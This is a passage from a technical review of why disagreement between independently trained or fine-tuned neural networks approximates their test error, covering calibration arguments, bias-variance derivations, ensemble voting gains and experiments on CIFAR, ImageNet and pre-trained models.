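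If this were true, the fraction of runs that misclassify a test image would be either 0 or $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. Jiang and colleagues plotted this fraction over test images and found that the values spread out smoothly instead of peaking at those two points. A Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, fitted them well. Disagreement was higher than error on a sizeable fraction of the images and lower on another, and the differences cancelled overall.

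Calibration produces this kind of cancellation. In the group with $q = 0.9$, two runs disagree 18% of the time on every input, but the error rate is 10% on nine inputs out of ten and 90% on the tenth, which averages to 18%. The easy-and-hard picture is a special case of class-aggregated calibration, in which the only vote shares are 0, 1 and $1/K$.

### Why one pair of runs is enough

The theorem concerns the average over all possible runs, but the disagreement of a single pair is usually close to the test error. This is only because disagreement varies little from pair to pair. A two-run ensemble is itself poorly calibrated, since its vote shares can only be 0, one half or 1, and a label on which both runs agree gets a share of 1, as if it were certain. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the CACE of two-run ensembles was between 0.42 and 0.46, several times that of 100-run ensembles.

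Jiang and colleagues give a partial account of this. If the GDE holds and no pair disagrees more often than $\kappa$ times the sum of its two error rates, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{Dis}) \;\leq\; 2\kappa^2\,\text{Var}(\text{TestErr}) + (4\kappa^2 - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{TestErr}]^2.$$

The constant $\kappa$ lies between 1/2 and 1. At $\kappa = 1/2$ the last term disappears, and disagreement varies less than the error does. The bound quickly becomes uninformative as $\kappa$ increases. For models that all err on 10% of inputs, $\kappa = 0.55$ still allows a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points in the disagreement rate. The measured standard deviations on CIFAR-10 were about 2 points, at an error of 34%.

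Nobody has proved that the vote shares of retrained networks must be calibrated. Shuffling the training data may be one reason they are, because two runs with different orders start with different examples and might behave as if they had separate training sets. But runs that use the same data in the same order from different initial weights are about as well calibrated. Jiang and colleagues see more promise in Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's hypothesis that networks with different starting weights come to rely on different features of the same images.

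### The case against the calibration explanation

Kirsch and Gal accept the theorem but argue that it explains little, because its assumption already contains its conclusion. Their version of the proof compares the vote share of the correct label on a random input with the vote share of the label that a randomly chosen run predicts there. Class-aggregated calibration holds exactly when these two quantities have the same distribution, which makes their means equal. The first mean is the average accuracy of the runs, and the second is the probability that two runs agree, so accuracy equals agreement and error equals disagreement.

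On this reading, calibration is a much stronger requirement than the GDE, which needs only the means to match. Kirsch and Gal show that the CACE is at most 2, whereas Jiang and colleagues had given the number of classes as the upper bound. Kirsch and Gal also note that a widely used software library already computed the same quantity under the name "static calibration error".

The theorem has content despite its easy proof, because researchers can observe calibration. Earlier studies had found deep ensembles well calibrated, but they mostly averaged the members' predicted probabilities and checked only the top class. The GDE requires the vote shares to be calibrated across all classes, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 provided separate evidence for that.

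Their second objection concerns what the disagreement rate measures. The short proof never mentions separate models, so it applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities. If a single network's probabilities are calibrated, two labels drawn at random from them differ as often as one such label is wrong. Kirsch and Gal conclude that disagreement in this sense captures total uncertainty. Part of that is uncertainty about the model, which more training data could reduce, and part is ambiguity in the input itself, such as a blurred photograph. Measuring uncertainty as one minus the sum of squared probabilities, the two parts add up exactly. For members with probabilities $p_k$ and averages $\bar p_k$,

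$$1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2 \;=\; \sum_k \text{Var}(p_k) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big].$$

The variance term measures how much the members differ, and the last term is the average uncertainty within one member.

Suppose half the members give class A a probability of 51% and the other half give it 49%. The total is 0.5, and the variance term contributes only 0.0002 of it because the members hardly differ. But if each member outputs only its more likely label, half output A and half output B, so two random members disagree half the time. Reducing probabilities to labels moves nearly all the uncertainty from the last term into the variance term. A high disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence that models have learned different things, although it can still be a good estimate of their error.

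Their most practical objection is that checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels. This makes the argument circular, because anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from the original data, an assumption Kirsch and Gal tested.

In one experiment, researchers trained 25 WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and evaluated them on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They ranked the images by how much the networks disagreed, then computed calibration errors on the 50,000 images with the least disagreement, adding about 10,000 more at a time. The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), its class-wise counterpart and the standard calibration error for the top predicted class all grew as images with more disagreement were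 added.

Yet test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between them levelled off at a roughly constant value. This result supports disagreement as an indicator of error but undermines calibration as the explanation. Kirsch and Gal ruled out that the curves flattened only because few images had high disagreement, since every step added thousands of images.

A second experiment used 25 pre-trained models, five from each of five architectures. Kirsch and Gal retrained only the last layer of each model, using the photographs in PACS, a data set that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They then tested the models on the other three styles together. Calibration again worsened as disagreement increased, even within single architectures. The same happened on ordinary ImageNet test images with an ensemble that had not been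 retrained. The problem therefore also occurs on familiar data, although unfamiliar data usually contain more inputs on which models disagree.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their paper. Unless calibration is already known to hold, checking the CACE requires labelled data, which they say "would defeat the purpose" of an estimate without labels. They argue that calibration can probably be assumed when the test data resemble the training data, but their own results are mixed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, networks that differed only in their initial weights had a CACE of 0.38, and their disagreement rate was 8.7 percentage points below their error.

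### The same equality from bias and variance

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, derive the GDE in a way that gives an exact condition for it to hold. If each label is written as a vector with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere, the squared distance between two labels is 0 when they match and 2 when they differ. The disagreement rate is therefore half the average squared distance between the predictions of two runs, and the error rate is half the average squared distance between a run's prediction and the true label.

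The average of the prediction vectors over all runs is simply the list of vote shares. Variance is the average squared distance of a run from that list, and squared bias is the squared distance of the list from the truth. Half the squared distance between two independent runs averages out to the variance, while the squared distance from a run to the truth averages out to squared bias plus variance. Taking means over all inputs,

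$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Dis}] = \text{variance}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{TestErr}] = \tfrac12\big(\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}\big).$$

The error therefore exceeds the disagreement rate by half the difference between squared bias and variance, and the GDE holds exactly when squared bias and variance are equal on average. In the group with $q = 0.9$, the variance is 0.18 on every input. The squared bias is 0.02 on the 90% of inputs where most runs are right and 1.62 on the other 10%, so it also averages 0.18.

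The equality is surprising because the textbook view is that larger models have less bias and more variance. Chen and colleagues prove that calibration makes squared bias exceed variance, on average, by exactly the members' own uncertainty, the last term in the split of total uncertainty above. This gap is zero when members output single labels, which gives the GDE, and close to zero when they output very confident probabilities.

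Chen and colleagues also found the relation on individual test images. For images that the networks classified correctly, the logarithm of the variance rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the squared bias. With 20 networks of the ResNet-50 type on ImageNet, a straight line accounted for 97.7% of the variation and had a slope of 0.90. With a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, it accounted for 99.6% and had a slope of 0.96. A slope of 1 would mean that variance is proportional to squared bias. The pattern was clearer in larger networks and absent from the smallest one, so there is no reason to expect the GDE to hold for every classifier. The pattern also disappeared when they replaced squared distance with cross-entropy.

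Chen and colleagues suggest using the variance to estimate the error on single inputs, whereas the GDE gives only an average over a data set. But squared bias exceeds variance on misclassified images, and a user without labels cannot tell which images those are. Low variance may mean either that the models are right or that they share a mistake.

They offer a second explanation based on neural collapse, in which the internal representations of training images from one class converge to a single point late in training. They model the representations of test images as those points plus random noise and, for two classes, derive limits on the ratio of squared bias to variance. The upper limit is about 3, and the lower limit falls towards zero as the class points move apart. These limits are too wide to imply a ratio of 1, so calibration remains the closer explanation of the GDE.

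### The equality does not determine the gain from voting

Two ensembles can satisfy the GDE with the same average member error rate and still gain very different amounts from voting. Suppose that both have very many members, choose between two classes and are perfectly calibrated. In the first ensemble, 90% of the members agree on a label for each input, and the other 10% choose the other label. In the second, the members split evenly on 36% of inputs and are unanimous and right on the rest.

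| | 90–10 split on every input | Even split on 36% of inputs, unanimous on 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Average member error | 18% | 18% |
| Disagreement rate | 18% | 18% |
| Disagreement-error ratio (DER) | 1 | 1 |
| Error of the majority vote | 10% | 18% |
| Ensemble improvement rate (EIR) | 44% | 0% |

In the first ensemble the favoured label is correct on 90% of inputs, so the vote is wrong on 10%. In the second, the vote can only guess on the evenly split inputs, so it gets half of them wrong, as a single member does. Disagreement therefore helps a vote when it is spread thinly across inputs, but not when the same amount is concentrated in even splits.

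Voting can remove at most half of the average member error of a calibrated ensemble choosing between two classes. If a share $m$ of the members predict the majority label, the vote is wrong with probability $1-m$ and a random member with probability $2m(1-m)$. Voting therefore removes a fraction $1 - \frac{1}{2m}$ of the average member's errors, which rises from zero at an even split towards one half as the members approach unanimity.

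An ensemble that gains more than this must have poorly calibrated vote shares. One example is the very large ensemble from the previous section, whose members err independently on 20% of inputs and disagree on 32%. About 80% of its members vote for the majority label, yet that label is almost always correct. Using the disagreement rate to estimate the members' error would give 32% instead of 20%.

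## Experiments: retraining one architecture with different seeds, widths and depths

The relation between disagreement and test error first appeared in experiments with separate training sets. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, drew two equal-sized, non-overlapping samples from the training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, on each sample and compared the two networks' predictions on the test images. The networks agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the correct labels. This held for the largest samples, of 25,000 images, and for small samples that produced inaccurate networks.

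In the experiments, two networks agreed at a rate close to their accuracy. For example, two networks that are each right on half of the images in a ten-class problem would agree on about 50% of them. If they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong labels, they would agree on only about 28%. If they had learned nearly the same thing from similar data, they would agree on far more than half.

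Nakkiran and Bansal also found the pattern outside neural networks, in kernel classifiers (which label an input by its similarity to the training examples) and in fully grown decision trees on 92 small data sets. The pattern was only approximate, and some kernel results deviated slightly from it.

"Distributional Generalization: A New Kind of Generalization" presents the match between disagreement rate and test error as one case of a broader tendency. Interpolating classifiers give test inputs labels in roughly the same proportions as the training data, including any labelling errors. In one experiment, the CIFAR-10 images were sorted into animals and objects, 30% of the cats were mislabelled as objects, and a network was trained until it fitted every label. The network then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while the other animals were largely unaffected. If a second classifier's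 predictions have nearly the same distribution as the true labels, the first classifier disagrees with the second about as often as it disagrees with the true labels, so the disagreement rate is close to the test error.

Nakkiran and Bansal tested this tendency in a smaller voting experiment. They trained 100 kernel classifiers on random samples of 5,000 handwritten digits, each time relabelling a random 40% of the zeros as ones. If the tendency holds for every image, about 60% of the classifiers should predict "zero" for a test image of a zero and 40% should predict "one". The vote shares differed from the label proportions by only 3.6 percentage points on average over all test images.

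At 60 to 40, two classifiers disagree on 48% of the zeros. Each is also wrong on 48% of them if the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, so disagreement equals error. With clean test labels, each classifier is wrong on only 40%, so disagreement overstates the error. The majority vote is always "zero", which is correct on the clean labels. Voting works well here because each classifier has memorised the noise in its own sample, and that noise differs between samples.

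### One training set, different seeds

Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that neural networks and decision trees behaved similarly when trained on the same data with only the random start changed, but they did not test whether disagreement still matched error in that case. Jiang and colleagues tested this with pairs of ResNet18 networks, each trained until it fitted its training images perfectly. The networks in each pair differed in their training images, their initial weights, the order of their training images, or both training images and initial weights.

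The table gives their averages over 100 networks of each kind, each trained on 10,000 images. The ratio is the disagreement-error ratio (DER) over distinct pairs.

| Difference between the runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | Ratio | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.04 | 67.9% | 69.5% | 1.02 |
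| Images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.04 | 68.2% | 69.8% | 1.02 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.91 | 68.1% | 59.5% | 0.87 |
| Order of images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.90 | 67.9% | 58.8% | 0.87 |

Two networks trained on the same images disagreed almost as often as networks trained on entirely different images. Changing both the images and the initial weights produced no more disagreement than changing the images alone. The effect of sharing a training set is visible in the last two rows, where disagreement is lower than the error by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on CIFAR-100.

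### Variation across training settings

A match between disagreement and test error could be a coincidence of one training recipe, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison for 32 versions of ResNet18. They combined two widths, two learning rates, two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and two batch sizes (the number of images per update), and trained each combination with and without data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. The versions differed only mildly in test error, but disagreement followed these differences closely on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

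The test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the two networks had separate training images, and 1 to 1.3 times when they shared images. Training on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images raised the error to between 50% and 60%, but the error still differed from the disagreement rate by only up to about 10% of that rate for separate images and 30% for shared ones.

The fit looks better when one pools augmented and non-augmented models than it does within either group. Jiang and colleagues report $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for:

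| Difference between the runs | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and initial weights | 0.888 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Images only | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.998 |
| Initial weights only | 0.923 | 0.881 | 0.983 |
| Order of images only | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.941 |

Augmentation lowers both error and disagreement, so networks trained with and without it form separate clusters. A line through two distant clusters fits well overall even if it fits poorly within each one. The drop is largest for networks that differ only in the order of their training images.

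Kendall's tau measures how consistently disagreement and test error order pairs of settings, and it is 1 when they always agree. For networks that differ only in data order, tau was 0.807 over both groups but 0.582 without augmentation. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.582 means that disagreement puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. Disagreement can therefore identify a clearly better setting, but it is less dependable for choosing among similar ones.

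Training more networks gives a more accurate estimate of test error. For non-augmented networks with different initial weights, the disagreement rate of one pair differed from the test error by 11.2% of the mean of the two rates, on average. Averaging over four pairs reduced the difference to 3.4%. The correlation across settings barely changed, so one pair may be enough to rank settings but not to estimate their error accurately.

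The evidence on depth comes from other architectures, because every ResNet18 has the same depth. Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 7, 10 and 13 layers and three widths on CIFAR-10, and disagreement approximately equaled test error. They also trained fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers on MNIST digits. Disagreement deviated more from error when these networks used the whole training set, but matched it when they used only 2,000 images. The experiments varied width, depth, weight decay and batch size together, so they show that the equality holds across such changes, but they don't isolate the effect of any one.

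All of these networks fitted their training data perfectly or nearly so. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) tested a wider range of models and found that the near-equality of disagreement and test error did not quite hold on some data sets. Nakkiran and Bansal had anticipated such a limit. If a classifier does not reproduce its training labels, its outputs already differ from the label distribution on the training data, so there is little reason to expect a match on test data.

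### Why random starts give varied predictions

Retraining a network from a new initialization takes a lot of compute, and several methods use less by generating many models from one trained network. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the two approaches by measuring how often the models each produced disagreed. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and also ran some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

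Snapshots of one network at different moments in its training were largely similar in both weights and predictions. Networks from different random starts had almost unrelated weights, and their predictions differed much more. Fort and colleagues then sampled new models around a trained solution in four ways:

- moving the weights in a random direction;
- switching off random units, a technique called dropout;
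- drawing each weight independently from a bell curve fitted to its recent values in training;
- drawing the weights jointly, along the main directions in which they had recently moved.

In every case the sampled models stayed close to the original network in their predictions, even when their weights had moved a long way.

To compare the methods fairly, Fort and colleagues plotted accuracy against the disagreement between a sampled model and a reference network, divided by the sampled model's error. Dividing by the error matters because weak models have more room to disagree. They also derived two limiting curves. In the best case the two models err independently. With $C$ classes, accuracy $a^*$ for the reference and $a$ for the sampled model, and wrong answers spread evenly, the disagreement rate is then one minus the probability that both models are right or both choose the same wrong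 label:

$$1 - a\,a^* - \frac{(1-a)(1-a^*)}{C-1}.$$

In the poor case the sampled model is just the reference with some labels changed at random, and the disagreement rate is

$$\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^* - 1}.$$

For ten classes and two models with 90% accuracy, the first formula gives a disagreement rate of 18.9%, or 1.89 times the error. The second gives zero, because randomly changing an accurate model's predicted labels lowers its accuracy, and these two models are equally accurate. If the changes lower accuracy to 80%, the disagreement rate is 11.3%, or 0.56 times the new error.

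Models sampled around one solution followed a curve of this second type, losing accuracy as their disagreement with the reference network increased. Networks trained from new initializations disagreed with the reference far more at similar accuracy, although less than they would have if their errors were independent. Their advantage over the sampled models was larger on harder data sets and with stronger networks. The generalization disagreement equality (GDE) corresponds to a disagreement-to-error ratio of 1, about midway between the ratio for a copy of the reference network and the ratio for a network with independent errors.

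The sampled models did slightly better than random relabelling. On CIFAR-100, the curve that fitted them best implied that when 5% of the correct labels changed, about half of the wrong ones did too. Sampling around one solution therefore mostly changes predictions that were already wrong.

Fort and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as a function of the weights. Training from different starts ends in different regions of low loss. Earlier researchers had found low-loss paths connecting such regions, but predictions changed along these paths while accuracy stayed fairly constant. Two networks with equal loss can therefore label many inputs differently, and sampling near one does not reach the other.

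Methods that save on training or storage often produce less diverse ensembles. Cyclic sampling, for example, repeatedly raises the learning rate during one long run to move the network to new solutions. In tests by Fort and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the solutions from successive cycles disagreed less than separately trained networks.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines BatchEnsemble, which saves parameters by having all members share one set of weights and differ only in small scaling factors at each layer. On handwritten digits, its members almost never disagreed, while members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially. Voting can't lower the error by more than the disagreement rate, so a vote among BatchEnsemble's members barely lowers it.

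Fort and colleagues found that the initial weights and the order of the data both contributed to diversity, with the initial weights contributing more. Jiang and colleagues found that the two contributed almost equally. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Fort and colleagues observed that shuffling the data adds more diversity at higher rates. Hardware can also contribute, as runs with the same initial weights and data order gave slightly different predictions on graphics processors but identical ones on Google's tensor processing units.

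### Capacity and the gain from voting

Widening a network increases its capacity, the complexity of the patterns it can fit. Theisen and colleagues varied capacity in several kinds of ensemble and compared the DER with the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), the share of the average member's errors that voting removes. The correlation between DER and EIR was at least 0.96 in six of eight combinations of model and data set, and about 0.8 in the other two, which both used a small data set on thyroid disease.

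Both quantities are divided by the average member error, which may account for part of the correlation. The fitted lines also differed between model types on the same data. Random forests on handwritten digits came close to the lower bound for ten classes in Theorem 2, while ensembles based on random features followed a noticeably different line. A DER value measured on one type of model therefore poorly predicts how much voting will improve another type.

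The random-feature ensembles show most clearly how capacity affects voting. Each member passes the input through a layer of fixed random units and trains only a simple classifier on their outputs, so the number of units sets its capacity. The members also train on different resamples of the data. On all three data sets, DER and EIR rose with capacity up to the interpolation threshold, where the members could just fit their training data without error. Both then fell, and DER dropped below 1 for large enough models.

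The test error of single models has a similar peak. As capacity grows, the error first falls, then rises to a maximum near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the set of perfect solutions at the threshold as marginal and low-dimensional. A model with barely enough capacity can fit the data perfectly in very few ways, so a slightly different sample or set of random units can lead to a very different fit. With more capacity there are many perfect fits, and training tends to end at smoother ones that resemble each other more.

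Averaging should therefore help most near the threshold, and theory partly supports this. *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction* (2026) analyses the equal-weight average of models of different sizes and finds that the peak in error shrinks but does not disappear. The neural-network experiment in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) seems to show a stronger effect: single networks showed the peak, but an ensemble of networks sampled by adding noise during training showed no pronounced peak. In one setting, however, the ensemble's loss stayed near the logarithm of 10, the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes, so the missing peak there is weak evidence that the ensemble had solved the problem.

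Theisen and colleagues tested deep ensembles of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 over a grid of widths and batch sizes. Each ensemble had five members, each trained for 100 passes over the data. They ran the grid once with a constant learning rate and once with a learning rate lowered after 75 passes, which made it easier to fit the training images perfectly.

In both versions, every ensemble with a DER below 1 consisted of interpolating networks. Some ensembles of interpolating networks had a DER of 1 or more, because the DER was often large at the interpolation threshold and then dropped quickly beyond it. Voting removed a much smaller share of the errors in ensembles well beyond the threshold than in ensembles that had not reached it.

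This result seems to conflict with the GDE, which implies a ratio of exactly 1, but much of the difference could come from how the ratio is defined. The DER also pairs each member with itself, so for five members it is 0.8 times the ratio over distinct pairs. An ensemble that satisfied the GDE exactly would therefore have a DER of 0.8, and one whose distinct pairs disagreed 1.2 times as often as its members erred would have a DER of 0.96, still below 1.

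### Random forests and Bayesian networks

Random forests behave differently beyond the threshold. Theisen and colleagues increased the maximum number of leaves per tree and found that DER and EIR rose until the trees fitted their training data perfectly, then stayed constant. A tree grows by splitting groups of training examples that contain more than one class, so once every group is pure, raising the leaf limit has no effect. Trees therefore stop growing at the point where voting helps most, which may explain why tree ensembles are so widely successful.

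Bayesian neural networks avoid the region beyond the threshold for another reason. The Bayesian approach draws many settings of the weights from a probability distribution instead of searching for the best one, so the networks do not fit their training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues used two published sets of 100 such draws, one for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and one for a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. Both ensembles had a DER above 1 and a high EIR.

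A high EIR does not make these the most accurate ensembles, because the EIR measures improvement relative to the average member's error. Members that fit their training data less well may make more errors individually, so their ensemble can still have a higher test error even if voting removes a larger share of those errors. The results of Theisen and colleagues are most useful for someone who has already trained one large interpolating network and is deciding whether to train several more.

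### Ensembles of small networks against one large network

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, compared ensembles with single larger models in regression, using random-feature models with more features than training examples. They proved that, without regularisation, the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as a single model of infinite width. Finite ensembles came close to single models with the same total number of features.

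By Krogh and Vedelsby's equation, averaging infinitely many members reduces the expected squared error by the variance of their predictions. For these models, that average is the infinitely wide model, so the variance is also the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model, and widening one member without limit reduces the expected error by the same amount. A large spread between members therefore means that they are still too narrow, and ensembling and widening remove the same part of the error.

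Dern and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks trained to predict house prices. Ensembles of networks with too few units to fit the data differed substantially from a single large network, and the difference shrank once the members had enough units. But their theory does not cover classification by majority vote, and random-feature models cannot fully explain the behaviour of neural networks, which also learn their features.

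Evidence from image classifiers supports the same conclusion. According to Dern and colleagues, Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that the predictions of an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks correlated strongly, image by image, with those of a single network four times as wide. The single network had about four times as many weights as the whole ensemble, because the number of weights in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width. A random-feature model has one trained weight per feature, so the theory can compare an ensemble and a single model with exactly the same number of trained weights.

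*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that as a ResNet50 became wider, its test error approached a limit, taken to be the error of an ensemble of four wide networks. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Predictions from random parts of the widest network's final layer improved at about the same rate as the parts became larger, as if each part were one member of an ensemble.

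Each added member also improves an ensemble less than the one before. Under squared error, averaging $M$ independent draws from one training procedure removes a fraction $1 - 1/M$ of the variance. That is 75% for four members and 87.5% for eight, so four members should achieve about 86% of the gain of eight. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports that four members achieve about 85% of the gain of eight for TabICLv2, a network for tabular data, in tests that included 170 classification data sets. By the same formula, the five-member ensembles of Theisen and colleagues would reach 80% of the possible gain.

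### Depth and regularisation

Depth can change disagreement much more than it changes error. *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) varies depth on its own in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. Disagreement between retrained networks increased with depth, almost fourfold on the Physics data set, where accuracy fell only a little.

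Disagreement cannot have matched error at both ends of that range. Disagreement can't exceed twice the error, so if the error had stayed exactly the same, the shallowest networks would have disagreed at most about half as often as they erred, and an estimate of error from two shallow runs would have been far too low. Regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, also affected stability. For example, stronger dropout increased disagreement in most cases, though the effect was small.

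*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that earlier work, including Jiang and colleagues' experiments, gives no conditions under which independently trained models will agree. The GDE relates disagreement to error but does not predict how either changes with depth.

### Why disagreement can track error while voting gains less

Disagreement can be an excellent guide to error across widths even as the benefit of voting disappears, because the two uses depend on different features of the same data. Suppose three networks of increasing width give these results, with disagreement measured between runs on the same training data:

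| Width | Average error | Disagreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Medium | 20% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Wide | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |

Disagreement is always within two points of the error, and the $R^2$ between them exceeds 0.999, so disagreement estimates error almost perfectly. But the most error that voting could remove falls from 40 points to 8 because the members disagree less. The upper limit on the EIR also falls, from 100% to 80%.

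Changes in the ratio of disagreement to error barely affect the correlation between the two, because the large differences in error dominate it. If disagreement were always exactly half of the error, the correlation would be perfect, even though voting could never remove more than half of the errors. The results of Jiang and colleagues are compatible with such changes in the ratio. If the error is between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, the ratio is between 1 and 0.77. This range has a modest effect on an estimate of the error but a large effect on the limit on the share of errors that voting can remove.

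The theory of Dern and colleagues suggests that the ratio should eventually fall further as width grows. If ever wider networks trained on the same data converged to the same function, as random-feature models do, their disagreement would approach zero, while their error would approach that function's error, which is generally not zero. The GDE would then fail for very wide networks, because disagreement would underestimate their error. Networks trained on separate data would still disagree, because the limiting function depends on the training data. Jiang and colleagues tested ResNet18 at only two widths, the standard one and its double, so their experiments cannot show whether real networks behave this way.

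Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the variance between networks fell as the number of parameters grew. In Chen and colleagues' terms, disagreement is the variance, and error is half the sum of variance and squared bias. Widening a network therefore keeps the ratio of disagreement to error at 1 only if squared bias falls as fast as variance. If variance falls faster, all the runs share a growing fraction of the remaining errors, which voting can't remove.

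## Experiments: pre-trained models

The networks in the previous section started from random weights. Most classifiers in practical use now start from weights learned in an earlier training run, called pre-training, usually on a very large and general data set. Fine-tuning then continues training on the smaller data set of the actual task, often after replacing the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores.

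If all the members of an ensemble start from one pre-trained network and change only a little, they may end up with similar weights and make similar predictions. A shared start doesn't cause this by itself, since Jiang and colleagues' networks disagreed almost as often with the same random starting weights as with different ones. Members that start from a pre-trained network also share the training that produced it.

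Ensembles of pre-trained models follow one of three designs:

- the members start from the same pre-trained weights and differ only in their fine-tuning;
- they start from separately pre-trained weights, which come from the same recipe with different random starts;
- their pre-training differs in kind, for example in its data, architecture or objective.

### Why fine-tuned networks stay close together

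Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs with networks trained from random weights. The tasks used chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They measured correctness disagreement by counting "uncommon mistakes", the inputs that exactly one of two networks gets wrong. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights had fewer of these than a fine-tuned network paired with one trained from scratch.

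Fine-tuned networks were also close in their weights. On the three kinds of picture other than X-rays, two fine-tuned networks were about a quarter as far apart as two trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between those of two trained networks. Accuracy didn't drop along the line between two fine-tuned networks, so both lay in the same region of low loss, called a basin. It did drop between networks trained from scratch, even when they started from the same random weights.

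These counts don't show how pre-training affects the disagreement-error ratio (DER), because the fine-tuned networks were also more accurate. More accurate networks make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer chances to disagree.

### Shared and separate pre-training compared

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured disagreement relative to error. They fine-tuned five copies of each of five ResNet-50 networks, which had been pre-trained on ImageNet from different random starts. An ensemble of five could then contain copies of one pre-trained network or one copy of each of the five. Both kinds of ensemble had the same average member error, so they differed only in how their members were related. The researchers tested both supervised pre-training, which uses labels, and self-supervised pre-training, which does not.

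The table gives their results on CIFAR-100. The ratio is each pair's disagreement divided by the larger of the two models' error rates, so it is slightly lower than the DER over distinct pairs. The ensembles average the members' predictions instead of taking a majority vote, so the last column is a close counterpart of the ensemble improvement rate (EIR).

| Pre-training | Starting weights | Average member error | Disagreement ÷ error | Ensemble error | Share of errors removed |
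|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Shared | 15.5% | 0.60 | 14.4% | 8% |
| Supervised | Separate | 15.5% | 0.83 | 13.2% | 15% |
| Self-supervised | Shared | 14.0% | 0.66 | 12.7% | 10% |
| Self-supervised | Separate | 14.0% | 0.80 | 11.9% | 15% |

Separate pre-training raised both the ratio and the gain. With supervised pre-training, disagreement rose from roughly 9% to 13% of images, and the ensemble's error fell by a further 1.2 points. Each extra point of disagreement removed about a third of a point of error, compared with only about an eighth for members with shared weights.

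Starting from the same pre-trained weights also makes disagreement a poor estimate of error. Two networks fine-tuned from the same supervised weights disagreed on about 9% of images, although each was wrong on more than 15%. Pre-training the networks separately narrowed this gap but did not close it.

The benefit of separate pre-training depended on the task. It lowered the ensemble's error on the scene photographs of SUN-397 by a further 2.4 points with supervised pre-training and 1.3 with self-supervised, but on CIFAR-10 by only 0.17 points with either. On chest X-rays, shared and separate weights gave almost the same ratio, between 0.39 and 0.44, and similar ensemble accuracy. Whether or not they started from the same weights, two networks were each wrong on nearly half of the X-rays but disagreed on only about a fifth, so they had most of their errors in common.

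### The cost of leaving the basin

Pushing ensemble members out of the shared basin during fine-tuning might make them more diverse with less computation than pre-training each one separately. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried this with cyclic sampling, which Fort and colleagues had tested on networks trained from scratch. With large enough steps on self-supervised weights, the ratio of disagreement to error reached 0.81, about the same as for separately pre-trained networks. But the average member error rose from 14.0% to 17.5%, because the networks lost part of what they had gained from pre-training.

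The ensemble of five made 18% fewer errors than its average member, a larger relative reduction than the separately pre-trained ensemble achieved. Its error was still 14.4%, slightly worse than that of one ordinary fine-tuned network.

Smaller steps worked better. The researchers fine-tuned one network normally, then trained each of the others from it with a raised learning rate. At the best setting, the members stayed in the basin, with a ratio of 0.72, and their ensemble error was 12.4%, between the errors for shared and separate weights.

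### Nineteen tasks with little training data

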